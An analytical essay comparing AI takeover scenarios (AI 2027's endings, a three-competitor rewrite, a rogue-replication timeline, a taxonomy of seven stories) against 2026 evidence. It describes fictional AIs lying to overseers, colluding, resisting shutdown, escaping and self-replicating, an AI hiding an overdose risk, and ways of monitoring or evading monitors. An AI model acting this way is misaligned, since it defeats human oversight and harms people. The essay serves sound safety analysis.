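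Agent-3's memory also consists of vectors. Some memory banks last for one task, and others connect all the copies that work for one company or do one kind of job. According to the notes in AI 2027, individual copies of Agent-4 have no drive to preserve themselves, because OpenBrain shuts copies down all the time. The collective does seek to survive and gain influence, for much the same reasons that human organisations do. If that is right, cutting the connection between copies might weaken the dangerous goal as well as the means of pursuing it. AI 2027 does not claim this, and its slowdown ending says that individual copies may still be misaligned when OpenBrain cuts the connection.

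Having many copies can also help the people overseeing them, as long as the copies can't share information with each other. OpenBrain's safety team can wipe a copy's memory, give it the same problem under a different pretext, and look for discrepancies.

### Two endings from one vote

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the story, wrote the race ending first because it seemed most plausible. It then wrote the slowdown ending as the most likely way for people to stay in control from the same starting point, but doesn't recommend it as a plan. The vote is 6–4 in both endings, so two people changing sides decides which one happens. Nothing earlier in the story determines how those two vote.

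| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Vote | 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 | 6–4 to slow down and reassess |
| Shared memory | Stays on; 400,000 copies of Agent-5 later share a global memory bank | OpenBrain locks it, and copies have to send one another English messages |
| Reasoning | Stays unreadable | Safer-1 and Safer-2 reason in English; people can't read Safer-3's reasoning |
| Oversight | Outclassed older models, and Agent-4, which colludes with its successor | Weaker models read every message; several dozen outside researchers join |
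| Next model | Agent-5, built to serve Agent-4 | Safer-1, misaligned but easy to watch; then Safer-2, aligned |
| Human decisions | The committee accepts quick fixes, then gives Agent-5 more and more autonomy | The committee takes in rival companies and lets all its members see one another's AI use |
| Control | People lose their last plausible chance around December 2027 | A small American committee keeps control of its AI; China's AI is misaligned |

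In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain first locks the shared memory. Agent-4's half a million copies have to communicate in English, and many have to invent new lies to support old ones. Weaker models read all the messages, and the safety team uses the lies this uncovers to train a lie detector.

The researchers then take frozen versions of Agent-4 from one week ago, two weeks ago and so on, isolate them, and ask each the same questions about its past research. They all claim that the work is too complicated for humans, but they contradict one another when asked detailed follow-up questions. The researchers discover that Agent-4 had mostly worked out how to interpret neural networks and was hiding this so that it could align the next model to itself, and OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down.

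OpenBrain builds Safer-1, which has no neuralese, only after this. The team adds software that paraphrases the model's reasoning, so that hidden codes are unlikely to survive, and uses separate copies to make, explain and carry out the plans for large tasks. Safer-1 is still misaligned, because its training is much the same as Agent-4's, but the researchers can see how it is misaligned. They try many training methods, read the resulting models' reasoning, and eventually produce Safer-2, which has the goals they intended.

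### The vote or the architecture?

These endings can't show whether the vote or the change in architecture matters more, because they differ in both. Separating the two effects would take two more stories, one in which the committee votes to race but the models are readable, and another in which it votes to slow down without changing the models' memory and reasoning.

AI 2027 comes close to describing the first of these in its remark about English reasoning. If Agent-4 had planned in English, the safety team might have had its plans in writing before October. Some of the people at OpenBrain who argued that the evidence was inconclusive would presumably have changed their minds. A committee determined to race could still have ignored the warnings. In the race ending, weaker models flag some of Agent-4's lies and the company takes no notice. But a written plan would have been harder to ignore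 than an ambiguous probe reading.

In the other missing story, OpenBrain would have more time and more experts, but it would lack most of the evidence that convinced its leaders. That evidence came from the messages Agent-4's copies had to write and from contradictions between isolated copies. The researchers might find other evidence, but little in the story suggests they would.

The architecture also affects the outcome in two separate ways. OpenBrain exposes Agent-4 by cutting the links between copies, while Agent-4 still thinks in neuralese. Readable reasoning comes later and makes it possible to build an aligned successor. Alexander combines these two effects when he writes that neuralese "dooms alignment" in one branch, while in the other the companies accept the loss in capability and stay with English. In the published story, OpenBrain adopts neuralese before the endings split, so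 it has to return to readable reasoning.

Going back slows OpenBrain down. Agent-4 speeds up AI research 70-fold and Safer-1 only 20-fold, and by December OpenBrain has lost its lead over DeepCent. A company in a hurry would not accept that delay, so from October onward the better architecture depends on the vote. In March, OpenBrain could have avoided the problem by keeping its models' reasoning in text. On balance, the architecture seems to matter more than the vote, because the vote is so important only once OpenBrain has built a system that its own staff can't check.

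*OpenBrain's alignment strategy from the Slowdown Ending*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, objects that this ending needs models that are both readable and strong enough to do the research. It argues from benchmark results that progress in models that reason in text would probably stall before they could replace the best programmers. At the time, the best model succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person a little over two hours. The predicted slowdown did not come. In November 2026, the evaluator METR put the figure for public models at up to 27 hours, on harder tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. The ending still needs models that are both readable and strong enough, and it could become unworkable if they lost more capability than they do in the story.

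OpenBrain also needs readable reasoning only temporarily. Safer-3 has a more advanced design, similar to Agent-4's, and its overseers rely on Safer-2 to understand it. By the time Safer-4 arrives, AIs have written most of the tests and the safety argument, and the researchers have one chance to get it right. The ending therefore depends heavily on the few weeks in which people can read the models' reasoning and find a training method that works.

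Even then, only the American AI is aligned. DeepCent had no time to slow down and used a quick alignment method that failed. In July 2028 its model, DeepCent-2, secretly offers to betray China in exchange for a share of the resources in space. It gets the smaller share because the American side is stronger, largely because of the computing power OpenBrain acquired from its rivals. So the hopeful ending depends on one dominant project as well as readable models.

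### How the premises compare with 2026

Most of these premises are dated 2027, so it is too early to call them wrong. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimated that reality was moving at 70–90% of the story's pace. At that rate, the twenty months from April 2025 to December 2026 cover 14 to 18 months of the story, reaching only its June to October 2026, before Agent-2, the theft or neuralese.

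OpenBrain's lead is the scenario's assumption that now looks least accurate. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that the top American companies were between zero and two months apart, and its *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* retells the story with several competing companies.

AI's growing role in research inside the companies looks much more like the story. In the story, AI makes research on algorithms 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. No real figure measures quite the same thing. In April 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made their coding about four times as fast, though they may overestimate this. Kokotajlo's own estimate in August was a twofold speed-up. A METR study had found that AI made developers only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. METR thought these figures were too low because people who expected AI to help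 were less likely to take part.

*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) estimated that OpenAI's agents completed without help 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks they were given in October, up from 23% in March. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

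Companies also use unreleased models for important work. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that an internal OpenAI model had disproved a famous conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. But in the scenario, OpenBrain doesn't start holding back its best model for long periods until Agent-2, so the harder test of this premise is still to come.

Public evidence doesn't settle whether frontier models still reason in readable text, and the story depends on this more than on any other premise. AI 2027 said that leading companies did not use neuralese, but that was in April 2025, and companies publish little about how they build their newest models. Even the amount of computing power they use for training is unclear enough that the AI Futures Project could not rule out having missed large training runs.

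Teams of agents exist, but they are much smaller than OpenBrain's. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) describes dozens of agents writing a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days under one researcher. Staff at the company Axiom Math also directed dozens of agents in checking the classification of finite simple groups. Far more copies of a model may be answering separate customers at any moment, but they aren't working on one project as Agent-3's copies are.

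In August 2026 METR reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated with one another. This gives reason to doubt one step of the slowdown ending, where locking the memory bank and watching the messages is enough to stop half a million copies from coordinating easily. Even in the story, the isolated copies all settle on the same first lie without contact.

No theft of model weights from a leading developer appears to have become public. China may be close to the leading models without one. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka put China's best downloadable model about three months behind the best publicly available closed models.

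| Premise | What depends on it in the story | How it stands in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One American company leads by three to nine months | One committee's vote is decisive; OpenBrain can slow down and absorb its rivals | The AI Futures Project's estimate is zero to two months |
| The best models stay in-house | Few experts can examine Agent-4; the leak causes a scandal | Companies have unreleased models; long withholding starts in January 2027 in the story |
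| Hundreds of thousands of copies do research | Agent-4 follows Agent-3 within six months; people can't check the work | Published projects use dozens of agents; AI's share of research is rising fast |
| People can't read the reasoning | Agent-4 hides its plans, and the evidence stays inconclusive | Not settled by public evidence |
| Copies share memory | Agent-4's copies act together and keep their lies consistent | Agents meant to be isolated have communicated anyway |
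| China steals the weights | DeepCent is only two months behind at the vote | No theft appears to be public; China's best downloadable model is about three months behind |

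## A rewrite of AI 2027 with three close competitors

In January 2026 the AI Futures Project published *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a new version of AI 2027 in which OpenBrain has two American rivals only a month behind it. Steven Veld wrote it, and Kokotajlo and Lifland helped choose what happens. Veld describes the close race as one of two main "independent variables". The other is what Agent-4 does when people try to shut it down. He kept the date at 2027 because changing too much at once "would muddy the analysis", and he expects events would go much the same way in 2030 or 2035 if AI still improved as quickly once it took over the research.

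In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, Agent-4 accepts its shutdown. *AI 2027* explains that Agent-4 doesn't try to escape in September because it will get to design its own successor as long as OpenBrain trusts it. That reason no longer applies in October, when OpenBrain's researchers start to uncover Agent-4's lies. Kokotajlo now calls Agent-4's passivity a flaw in the ending, and in the rewrite Agent-4 resists.

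### From a hospital accident to a divided universe

The three American companies compete for customers and investors as well as research results, so they release powerful agents in May and June 2027. A hospital network asks NeuroMorph's model to update the software that dispenses medication. The model removes a safety check to make the software faster, and four intensive-care patients die. Its records show that it had identified the risk of an overdose and didn't tell the engineers.

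The deaths set off protests among a public already angry about unemployment. NeuroMorph withdraws the model and raises the share of its computing power it uses for safety from 4% to 9%. Congress requires the companies to give their model weights to the Department of Energy for testing and provides $1.5 billion for research on understanding and controlling AI. As a result, officials are more ready to act in October, when a whistleblower leaks OpenBrain's memo about Agent-4.

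By then the third company, Elaris Labs, has a mostly aligned model called Elara-3. NeuroMorph merges into Elaris, and the President orders Elara-3 and Agent-4 to test each other. The results are ambiguous, but the White House concludes that Agent-4 is probably misaligned and orders OpenBrain to shut it down. In November the President makes OpenBrain sell most of its computing power to Elaris, which devotes 20% of its total to alignment and control.

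But Agent-4 has prepared for this, and China already has a copy. That copy has allied itself with DeepCent's model, which is also misaligned. Other copies spread abroad, more than a dozen countries start using them, and the two AIs gain influence over weapons. In December Iran attacks an Elaris data centre, and Russia and China warn that further American progress could justify a nuclear response.

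The two misaligned AIs then offer Elara-3 a deal, which it reports to the White House. DeepCent's model gets half of space, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and Elara-3 looks after the last quarter for the United States and its allies. The misaligned AIs have little interest in Earth and leave it to Elara-3. All three design another AI, Consensus-1, to enforce the deal. People outside the top of the American government know only about a public arms-control treaty, which Consensus-1 also enforces.

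### Which change made the difference?

People do worse here than in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, where their AI secures most of space. The two stories differ in both the closeness of the race and Agent-4's resistance, so we can't attribute the worse outcome to either one alone.

| | OpenBrain leads by three to nine months | Two American rivals are one month behind |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-4 accepts shutdown | *AI 2027*, slowdown ending: people and their AI get most of space | No published story |
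| Agent-4 resists shutdown | No published story | The 2026 rewrite: people and their AI get a quarter |

The race ending doesn't belong in the table, because nobody in it tries to shut Agent-4 down.

Let R be 1 if OpenBrain has close rivals and 0 if it doesn't, and let S be 1 if Agent-4 resists and 0 if it doesn't. The share of space left to people is then

h = h₀ + aR + bS + cRS,

where a is the effect of close rivals alone, b is the effect of resistance alone, and c is whatever extra effect comes from having both. The slowdown ending gives h₀ and the rewrite gives h₀ + a + b + c. Subtracting one from the other gives only the sum of the three effects.

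Suppose, for illustration, that "most of space" means 80%, so that the share falls by 55 points to 25%. Resistance alone might have reduced it to 5%, and close rivals might then have raised it by 20 points by supplying an aligned alternative. Or close rivals alone might have reduced it to 25%, with resistance making no difference. The published stories are fully consistent with both cases, even though competition protects people in the first and causes the entire loss in the second.

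The plots do give reasons for what happens, which makes it possible to sketch the missing stories. If OpenBrain had a comfortable lead and Agent-4 resisted, the government would have no Elara-3 to fall back on. OpenBrain would have to build a safer and slower model while China had a copy of Agent-4. Veld thinks the misaligned AIs would have taken over if they had had longer before Elara-3 overtook them, and in this version they probably would take over.

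If there were close rivals and Agent-4 accepted its shutdown, the United States would still have Elara-3, and DeepCent, which starts the story more than six months behind, would not have Agent-4's help. That looks like the best of the four outcomes. In these sketches, Agent-4's resistance to shutdown causes the loss, and competition reduces it.

This depends heavily on Elara-3 being aligned, and Veld's smaller changes to *AI 2027* matter here. He made alignment slightly easier, the American government somewhat more competent, and AI's powers of persuasion more important. He is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team, and says this is partly why Elaris succeeds. Under the original assumptions, three companies might have produced three misaligned models. A less competent government might also have kept Agent-4 running, because the test results were so ambiguous. The change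 to persuasion works against people, because it helps Agent-4 win over foreign leaders.

Elaris also keeps its model's reasoning readable until the summer, after finding that neuralese makes bad behaviour harder to catch. It switches to neuralese only when it has better tools for looking inside the model. The slowdown ending also relies on a period of readable reasoning, so the rewrite gives little reason to think that competition can replace readable reasoning. Competition may only make it more likely that at least one company chooses it.

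Even the two main variables may not be independent. A government with another good model loses less by shutting Agent-4 down, which gives Agent-4 more reason to plan its resistance.

The final division of space is also only one of the outcomes Veld considers plausible from the same starting point. In a note, he says the deal might instead collapse, in which case the misaligned AIs would attempt a takeover and a world war would follow. He couldn't tell which was more likely, and chose the deal largely because it was easier to model.

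Kokotajlo found the upheaval followed by a grand treaty "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic". He still takes it seriously because similar things happen quite often in the group's tabletop exercises, in which people act out a crisis. But he suggests that the United States might instead have kept racing and "won everything", or that a third world war might have broken out. Those possibilities range from almost the best result for people to almost the worst, so a complete table would need many stories in each cell.

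### Three effects of a close race

Veld expects a close race to have three main effects, and he doesn't think they all point the same way.

He thinks race pressure makes catastrophe more likely because companies put more computing power into making their models capable and less into alignment and control. He gave this little weight in the story because OpenBrain uses only 3% of its computing power on alignment in *AI 2027* anyway. That is a reasonable choice for a writer, but it makes the rewrite a poor test of race pressure, because OpenBrain has hardly any safety work left to cut. A better test would start with a company that uses 30% of its computing power on alignment.

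The number of companies can also rise without the pressure rising. In *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project offered as a recommendation in July 2026, dozens of companies catch up with the leaders while governments delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan relies on a verified slowdown agreed by the United States and China. Many companies are then close together, but the agreement removes much of their reason to hurry.

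Veld thinks earlier public release probably reduces both the risk of losing control and the risk of a few people gaining too much power, because people see what the models can do, watch the companies more closely and spend more on safety. But in *AI 2027*, releasing Agent-3 to the public doesn't expose its misalignment. The rewrite adds an accident that investigators can trace to the model's own decision.

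One reader commented that four deaths would make headlines for only a day, and guessed that it would take about 10,000 deaths to change attitudes so much. The number has no particular basis, but the doubt is fair, because release only gives the public a chance to notice a problem, and the writer of a story decides whether they notice it.

Veld calls the effect of having more varied models uncertain, and a simple calculation shows why. Suppose each company has a 30% chance of building an aligned model, independently of the others. With one company, the chance of at least one aligned model is 30% and the chance of at least one misaligned model is 70%. With three companies, these become

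1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66% and 1 − 0.3³ ≈ 97%.

Both chances go up, so the result depends on which kind of model prevails when they meet. Real companies also copy one another's methods, so they would tend to succeed or fail together, and the gain from having three would be smaller.

The close race is over by November, when the government has concentrated most of the country's effort in Elaris. In a 2025 response to *AI 2027*, the blogger Gatlen argued that several American companies would stay near the front because they could learn from one another's released models, papers and former staff. Gatlen also thought the political influence of companies such as Google and Meta would make it hard for a government to combine them or favour one. The rewrite keeps the companies close, as Gatlen expected, but still has the government favour one of them. Its forced sale is harder to believe than the one in *AI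 2027*, because this time OpenBrain is the company that gives up its computing power.

Veld was surprised that the two hopeful endings look so alike. He had tried one ending without Consensus-1 and another in which it protected the interests of many nations, and ran into problems with both. He doesn't know whether that reveals something about the world or his own lack of imagination, since he took the idea of Consensus-1 from *AI 2027*. The merger may also help explain the resemblance, because both stories reduce the American side to one project before the bargaining starts, which makes a similar bargain easier to reach.

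### Could the AIs keep their bargain?

*AI 2027* and the rewrite both assume that AIs with different goals can make a deal and hold each other to it. *AI 2027* supports this assumption by arguing that anyone who can align a superintelligence to a written specification can also align one to a treaty. Each country then gradually replaces its chips with new ones that can run only the treaty-enforcing AI. If one side cheats when the replacement is 30% complete, it has to fight 30% of its own infrastructure as well as all of its opponent's. Neither side has to trust the other, but each must be able to check that the replacement is happening.

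Gatlen doubts that AIs could get that far, even though they could gain from a deal. A weaker AI could still do serious damage, for example by getting its government to attack data centres, so even a stronger one might prefer to negotiate. Gatlen illustrates this with invented numbers. If *AI 2027*'s Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart fight, Agent-5 wins 40% of the time, the Chinese AI wins 10%, and both are destroyed in the other 50%. If they instead held a lottery that deleted the Chinese AI with 80% probability and Agent-5 with 20%, each would double its chance of surviving and taking control.

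But someone has to make sure that the loser is really deleted, and no stronger third party exists to do it. Building a joint successor also has problems. The weaker AI may be unable to tell whether the stronger one is cheating, the work may take long enough for people to become suspicious, and the AIs would have to combine two sets of values spread throughout two neural networks. Gatlen gave a 90.1% chance that Agent-5 would need more than a year to extract and transplant its values accurately. This figure is a guess, and Gatlen admits to knowing little about verifiable contracts.

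The problem of combining values is most serious in the race ending of *AI 2027*, where Consensus-1 inherits the goals of both its parents. It is less serious in the rewrite, where Consensus-1 has to enforce a boundary between three AIs that keep their own goals. Its designers still have to solve alignment well enough to trust it, and in the story they are only "fairly certain" that they have.

The rewrite also partly addresses verification and time. Making enough of the new chips takes nearly a year. Until the first ones arrive, the countries shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power and cut the high-speed cables between the remaining chips, so that nobody can train a better model. Human inspectors can check both measures without trusting an AI. The weak points are hidden data centres and biological weapons. Intelligence agencies hope to keep hidden data centres below 5% of the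 total. Biological weapons need far less equipment, and the United States tries to find them through mass surveillance.

Consensus-1 is supposed to be the missing third party that enforces the deal, but the three AIs must check its design before it can enforce anything. If one of them is much better at AI research, it could hide something in the design that the others would miss. The rewrite makes this less likely by keeping the two sides close in ability in December, so the settlement here depends on a close race between countries.

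A reader of the AI Futures Project's post raised two further problems. To bargain, Agent-4 and its ally have to prove that they have weapons they have been trying to conceal. Other governments would also wonder why the United States was giving up its advantage. Veld says leaders sign because they misunderstand how much the treaty covers, are easy for the AIs to deceive, and have few alternatives to war. That might explain why they sign, but it doesn't solve the problem of proving that the weapons exist.

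In November the misaligned AIs put their chance of taking over at only 10%, and in December they would still probably lose a war. They get three quarters of space anyway because Elara-3, which negotiates for the human side, wants to avoid the deaths a war would cause and would rather have a small share for certain than risk losing everything. A negotiator more willing to gamble would have held out for far more. The human side's quarter therefore depends on attitudes to risk at least as much as on the number of companies.

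If Gatlen is right about enforcement, people may not benefit. In the story, the October alliance between Agent-4 and DeepCent's model makes both AIs more dangerous, while the December settlement between AIs prevents a war. The alliance is much easier to keep because neither AI can seize power without the other. The settlement has to survive a period in which Elara-3 could become strong enough to defeat the others. Enforcement problems could therefore destroy the settlement that protects people and leave the harmful alliance intact.

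## Scenarios in which AI copies run outside the company

In the rewrite with three close competitors, copies of Agent-4 do not run abroad until late 2027. Alvin Ånestrand's *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (2025) has uncontrolled AIs appear more than a year earlier. It diverges from AI 2027 in mid-2026, when a developer releases the weights of a model that can keep itself running and copy itself without human help.

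Ånestrand calls such systems rogue AIs because nobody can control them any more, though most of them are not disobedient. People deliberately release them with instructions and some starting money, and many keep following those instructions. The trouble in this story therefore starts without any misaligned AI.

### From one release to a million copies

By November 2026 about 100,000 copies are running. Ånestrand estimates that 70% of them only try to earn money, mostly for whoever launched them. States equip another 20% for cyberwarfare. About 7% have miscellaneous aims, such as helping as many people as possible or spreading a particular message, and 3%, or about 3,000 copies, are destructive. Governments hunt the destructive copies first, which keeps their number down, but AIs from the other groups keep turning destructive. The destructive copies hack about as well as human professionals,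 and most of their attacks fail.

If the spread began with one copy at the start of July, reaching 100,000 by mid-November would take

log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 doublings,

or one about every eight days. Growth then slows sharply. The population reaches about a million in April 2027, which means a doubling only every six or seven weeks.

One reader thought Ånestrand had underestimated how far these AIs would go in recruiting human followers. He replied that he had expected larger effects himself, until he considered how much computing power each copy needs. If rogue AIs can get a share s of the world's computing power C, and each copy needs an amount c, the most that can run is

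N = sC / c.

He put the limit at a few million for a model as large as Agent-2. If an equally capable model needed a tenth of the computing power, the limit would be ten times as high, so the story depends on capable models staying large.

In February 2027 China steals Agent-2, as in AI 2027. The United States responds with more cyberattacks and lets Agent-2 carry them out autonomously. Agent-2's weights soon leak, and within a month most of the rogue population is running on it. OpenBrain's rivals get it too, which cuts OpenBrain's lead to two months. OpenBrain has little reason to keep the model to itself and releases it in April. A terrorist group uses Agent-2 to start work on a biological weapon, and some protests against AI draw more than 50,000 people.

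In October, Agent-4 escapes after discovering a plan to shut it down. Constant crises have already pushed governments towards cooperation, and this threat brings the United States and China closer together. Agent-4 takes over the other rogue AIs and gains a place in the settlement. The world ends up split into two politically balanced "half-worlds" that expand into the solar system together, with a superintelligence enforcing their treaty.

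### How much of this follows from open weights?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer who publishes a model's weights permanently gives up the ability to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. Users can also remove many of the safeguards. If enough people download a model, at least one of them would very likely send out copies with harmful instructions.

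The copies would multiply only if the model could also survive without help and either pay for computing power or take it. A weak model with open weights would produce only a few failed experiments.

Agent-2 leaks for a different reason. OpenBrain hasn't released the model yet, but the American government exposes it by using it as a weapon, which it could have done even if nobody had ever published a model's weights. Since Agent-2 replaces most of the earlier rogue AIs, much of the disruption in 2027 comes from the government's decision.

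Ånestrand also chooses how governments respond. He rules out shutting down most data centres as too expensive, so his governments monitor computing power and require cloud companies to identify their customers. Another reader suggested that OpenBrain might have Agent-2 examine the open model and, if it proved dangerous, lobby for a ban on open releases and buy up the confiscated computing power. This plan would come too late to recall the first model, because OpenBrain doesn't have Agent-2 until January 2027. But it would concentrate AI in one company, whereas Ånestrand's ending divides power evenly.

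The weakest step in the scenario is the one from disruption to lasting cooperation. In April 2027 OpenBrain's net approval rating is −32%, compared with −28% at the same point in AI 2027. The share of Americans who call AI the country's most pressing problem is 8%, compared with 5%. These differences are small for a world with a million uncontrolled AIs. The governments that are supposed to cooperate are also adding to the problem, since cyberwarfare agents have grown to a quarter of the rogue population.

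While planning the story, Ånestrand said that most events before Agent-4's escape would match AI 2027, because the early rogue AIs are too weak to be a major concern. This suggests that the open release matters less to the ending than the escape does. An AI can escape without open weights, as Agent-4 does in Veld's rewrite, where it also negotiates a place in a treaty. However, Ånestrand partly credits the earlier crises for the political will behind the settlement. Testing how much they contributed would require rewriting his story with the escape but without the mid-2026 release.

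### Four other stories with uncontrolled copies

Before writing his own story, Ånestrand compared four others in which AIs spread beyond human control. He wanted ideas about what Agent-4 might do, and said he wasn't trying to judge which story was most plausible. The table covers those four stories and his own.

| Story | Do people notice the spread? | How capable is the first such AI? | Where does it get computing power? | Ending |
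|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Rogue Replication Timeline* | Yes, within months | Well behind the leading company's models | Mostly buys it with its earnings | Two half-worlds share the solar system under a treaty |
| *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years* | No | The leading company's own model, which soon writes nearly all its code | Keeps using the company's, through copies still inside | Engineered diseases bring down civilisation, and the AI defeats the survivors |
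| *Scale Was All We Needed, At First* | Yes, the developer announces it | DeepMind's most sophisticated model | Unclear; it may be demanding more | The AI takes its demands to the US president |
| *It Looks Like You're Trying to Take Over the World* | Largely not | Becomes extremely powerful after it spreads | About a billion hijacked devices | The AI wipes out humanity within a month |
| *AI and Leviathan* | Yes | Weak | Infected computers | Strong states conquer failed ones; engineers later build superintelligence without much care |

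Humanity loses outright in two of the five scenarios, the same two in which the AI spreads largely unnoticed. In scenario discovery terms, "unnoticed" has 100% coverage and 100% density for that outcome. But five scenarios contain ten possible pairs, so a feature that picks out two at random has a one-in-ten chance of matching those two. Someone who checked four unrelated features of this kind would find at least one perfect match about 34% of the time (1 − 0.9⁴).

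The writers also didn't assign these features at random. A writer who wants the AI to win has a good reason to keep its escape secret, since secrecy gives the AI time to prepare. The pattern may therefore reveal more about how people construct takeover plots than about what detection would achieve.

The conclusions may depend more on whether the escaped AI can train a stronger version of itself. In *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years*, the copies outside work with copies that are still improving inside the company. In *It Looks Like You're Trying to Take Over the World*, the AI collects enough computing power to train itself after escaping. Rogue AIs in Ånestrand's story can make only small adjustments until Agent-4 escapes, and he thinks those in *AI and Leviathan* couldn't improve quickly because training needs so much computing power. Running many copies takes far less computing power than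 training a better model, so a large rogue population could be a serious nuisance without becoming more dangerous each month. Both deadly stories also assume advanced robots. Without them, an AI that killed everyone would have trouble keeping its power stations running.

The most useful comparison is between Ånestrand's story and *AI and Leviathan*, which both begin with weak AIs that everyone knows about but have almost opposite political results. Governments learn to cooperate in Ånestrand's story, while in *AI and Leviathan* countries rush to nationalise computing power and telecommunications, and the internet breaks into separate parts. The stories also differ in other ways, including a much slower arrival of superintelligence in *AI and Leviathan*. Still, either reaction to the same cyberattacks is easy to imagine, which is a strong reason to treat the government response as a separate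 premise.

In two of the five stories, uncontrolled copies exist but humanity survives. If either story is plausible, such copies aren't enough by themselves to cause extinction. They aren't necessary for it either if the race ending of AI 2027 is plausible, because Agent-4 and its successor gain power in that ending while working for OpenBrain. But all five stories include uncontrolled copies, so comparing them can't show what difference the copies make. The comparison is even less useful for judging the effect of open weights, because only Ånestrand's story begins with an open release, while in the others the AI escapes or leaks.

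### How far open models trail closed ones

Ånestrand assumed that someone would openly release a comparable model about six months after a developer built the first one able to spread by itself. The lags measured for 2026 are close to six months, although they vary with the test.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long ago a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score on a general index. On 3 December, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Companies may have reached these scores earlier with unreleased models, so the lag behind their in-house models could be longer.

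Hacking ability is more relevant to this scenario than a general score. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which Barry published in October for the research group Epoch AI, bases its estimate on GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. In July, AISI had estimated that the earlier GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind on AISI's own tests, compared with six to ten months for open models released during most of 2025.

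Open models may also do better on tests whose questions are public. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones and eight to ten on private ones. Even with the longer lag, the events in Ånestrand's story would happen only a few months later.

### Did the mid-2026 wave happen?

Strong open models arrived roughly on his schedule. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and Krywko (2026) reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot planned to publish the weights of Kimi K3 by 27 July. There is no public sign that a wave of self-replicating AIs followed. On 9 October, Sourbut (2026) wrote in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* that AIs had broken out of containment and into other organisations' systems, but that full escape remained hypothetical. The cases Fortune (2026) described in August involved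 closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI that AISI was testing.

The lack of reports is good evidence against this story, in which the spread causes public alarm within months, but much weaker evidence against a secret escape like the one in *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years*.

Models may not yet be capable enough for these scenarios. In October Anthropic published tests of whether models could spread from machine to machine without human help. According to Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026), GLM-5.2 and stronger models managed the whole process, but only in simplified tests with some security steps removed. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reported that small models could do many of the steps separately but couldn't yet combine them. Anthropic expected them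 to be able to by the end of 2026. If they are, Ånestrand's limit of a few million copies will look too low, because small models don't need data centres.

Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, objected that the experiment was "engineered to succeed". He said that the researchers had explicitly told the models to spread and had made the task too easy. The first objection is fair against the idea that an AI would decide to spread by itself, but it barely weakens Ånestrand's story, where people give that instruction. The second objection applies in both cases.

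The wave could also just be late. At the 70–90% pace Lifland and colleagues estimated, an event due in July 2026 would happen between about September 2026 and January 2027. Ånestrand's start date was wrong, but it's too early to conclude that his premise was wrong too.

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working attacks on software and deliberately reduced it before publishing the weights. It is uncertain how long this reduction will last. AISI warns that people with the weights can often easily undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests, and they might be able to restore a missing skill too.

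Open models can also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* notes that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. A critic quoted in the article replies that attackers can change tactics in a week, which a hospital can't do. The article also reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models covered certain closed models and apparently no open ones, so the summer's incidents had not led Washington to extend those reviews to open models. Those incidents were far smaller, however, than the crises that force governments to act in Ånestrand's story.

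## Takeover stories with one AI or many

In Ånestrand's story, a million uncontrolled AIs cause constant trouble, but they affect the final settlement much less than Agent-4 does after it takes them over. This suggests the number of AIs matters less than whether they act together. People disagreed about whether many AIs would be more dangerous than one well before *AI 2027*, and they still do.

### Seven stories side by side

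*Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios* (Clarke and Martin, 2021) compares seven well-known stories in which AIs with goals that people wouldn't want end up making the most important decisions about the future. Three variables are enough to tell the stories apart: whether AI's abilities jump suddenly, whether one AI takes over or several, and where the bad goals come from. The bad goals can come from outer misalignment, where the developer trains the AI to pursue the wrong thing, or from inner misalignment, where the AI picks up some other goal during training, regardless of what the developer rewarded. Clarke and Martin's follow-up also compares how strongly competition pushes people to deploy AI in each story and how easily people could correct the AIs with case-by-case fixes.

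| Story | Speed | AIs that take over | Misalignment | Competitive pressure | Ease of correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box | Sudden | One | Outer or inner (two versions) | Matters little after release | No time to correct anything |
| Flash Economy | Sudden | Several | Outer | Enough to get the AIs deployed | Perhaps fairly high, but little time |
| What Failure Looks Like, part 1 | Gradual | Many | Outer | Quite strong | Moderate |
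| Another (Outer) Alignment Failure Story | Gradual | Many | Outer | Somewhat strong | Lower than in part 1 |
| Production Web | Gradual | Many | Outer | Very strong | Moderate or a little lower |
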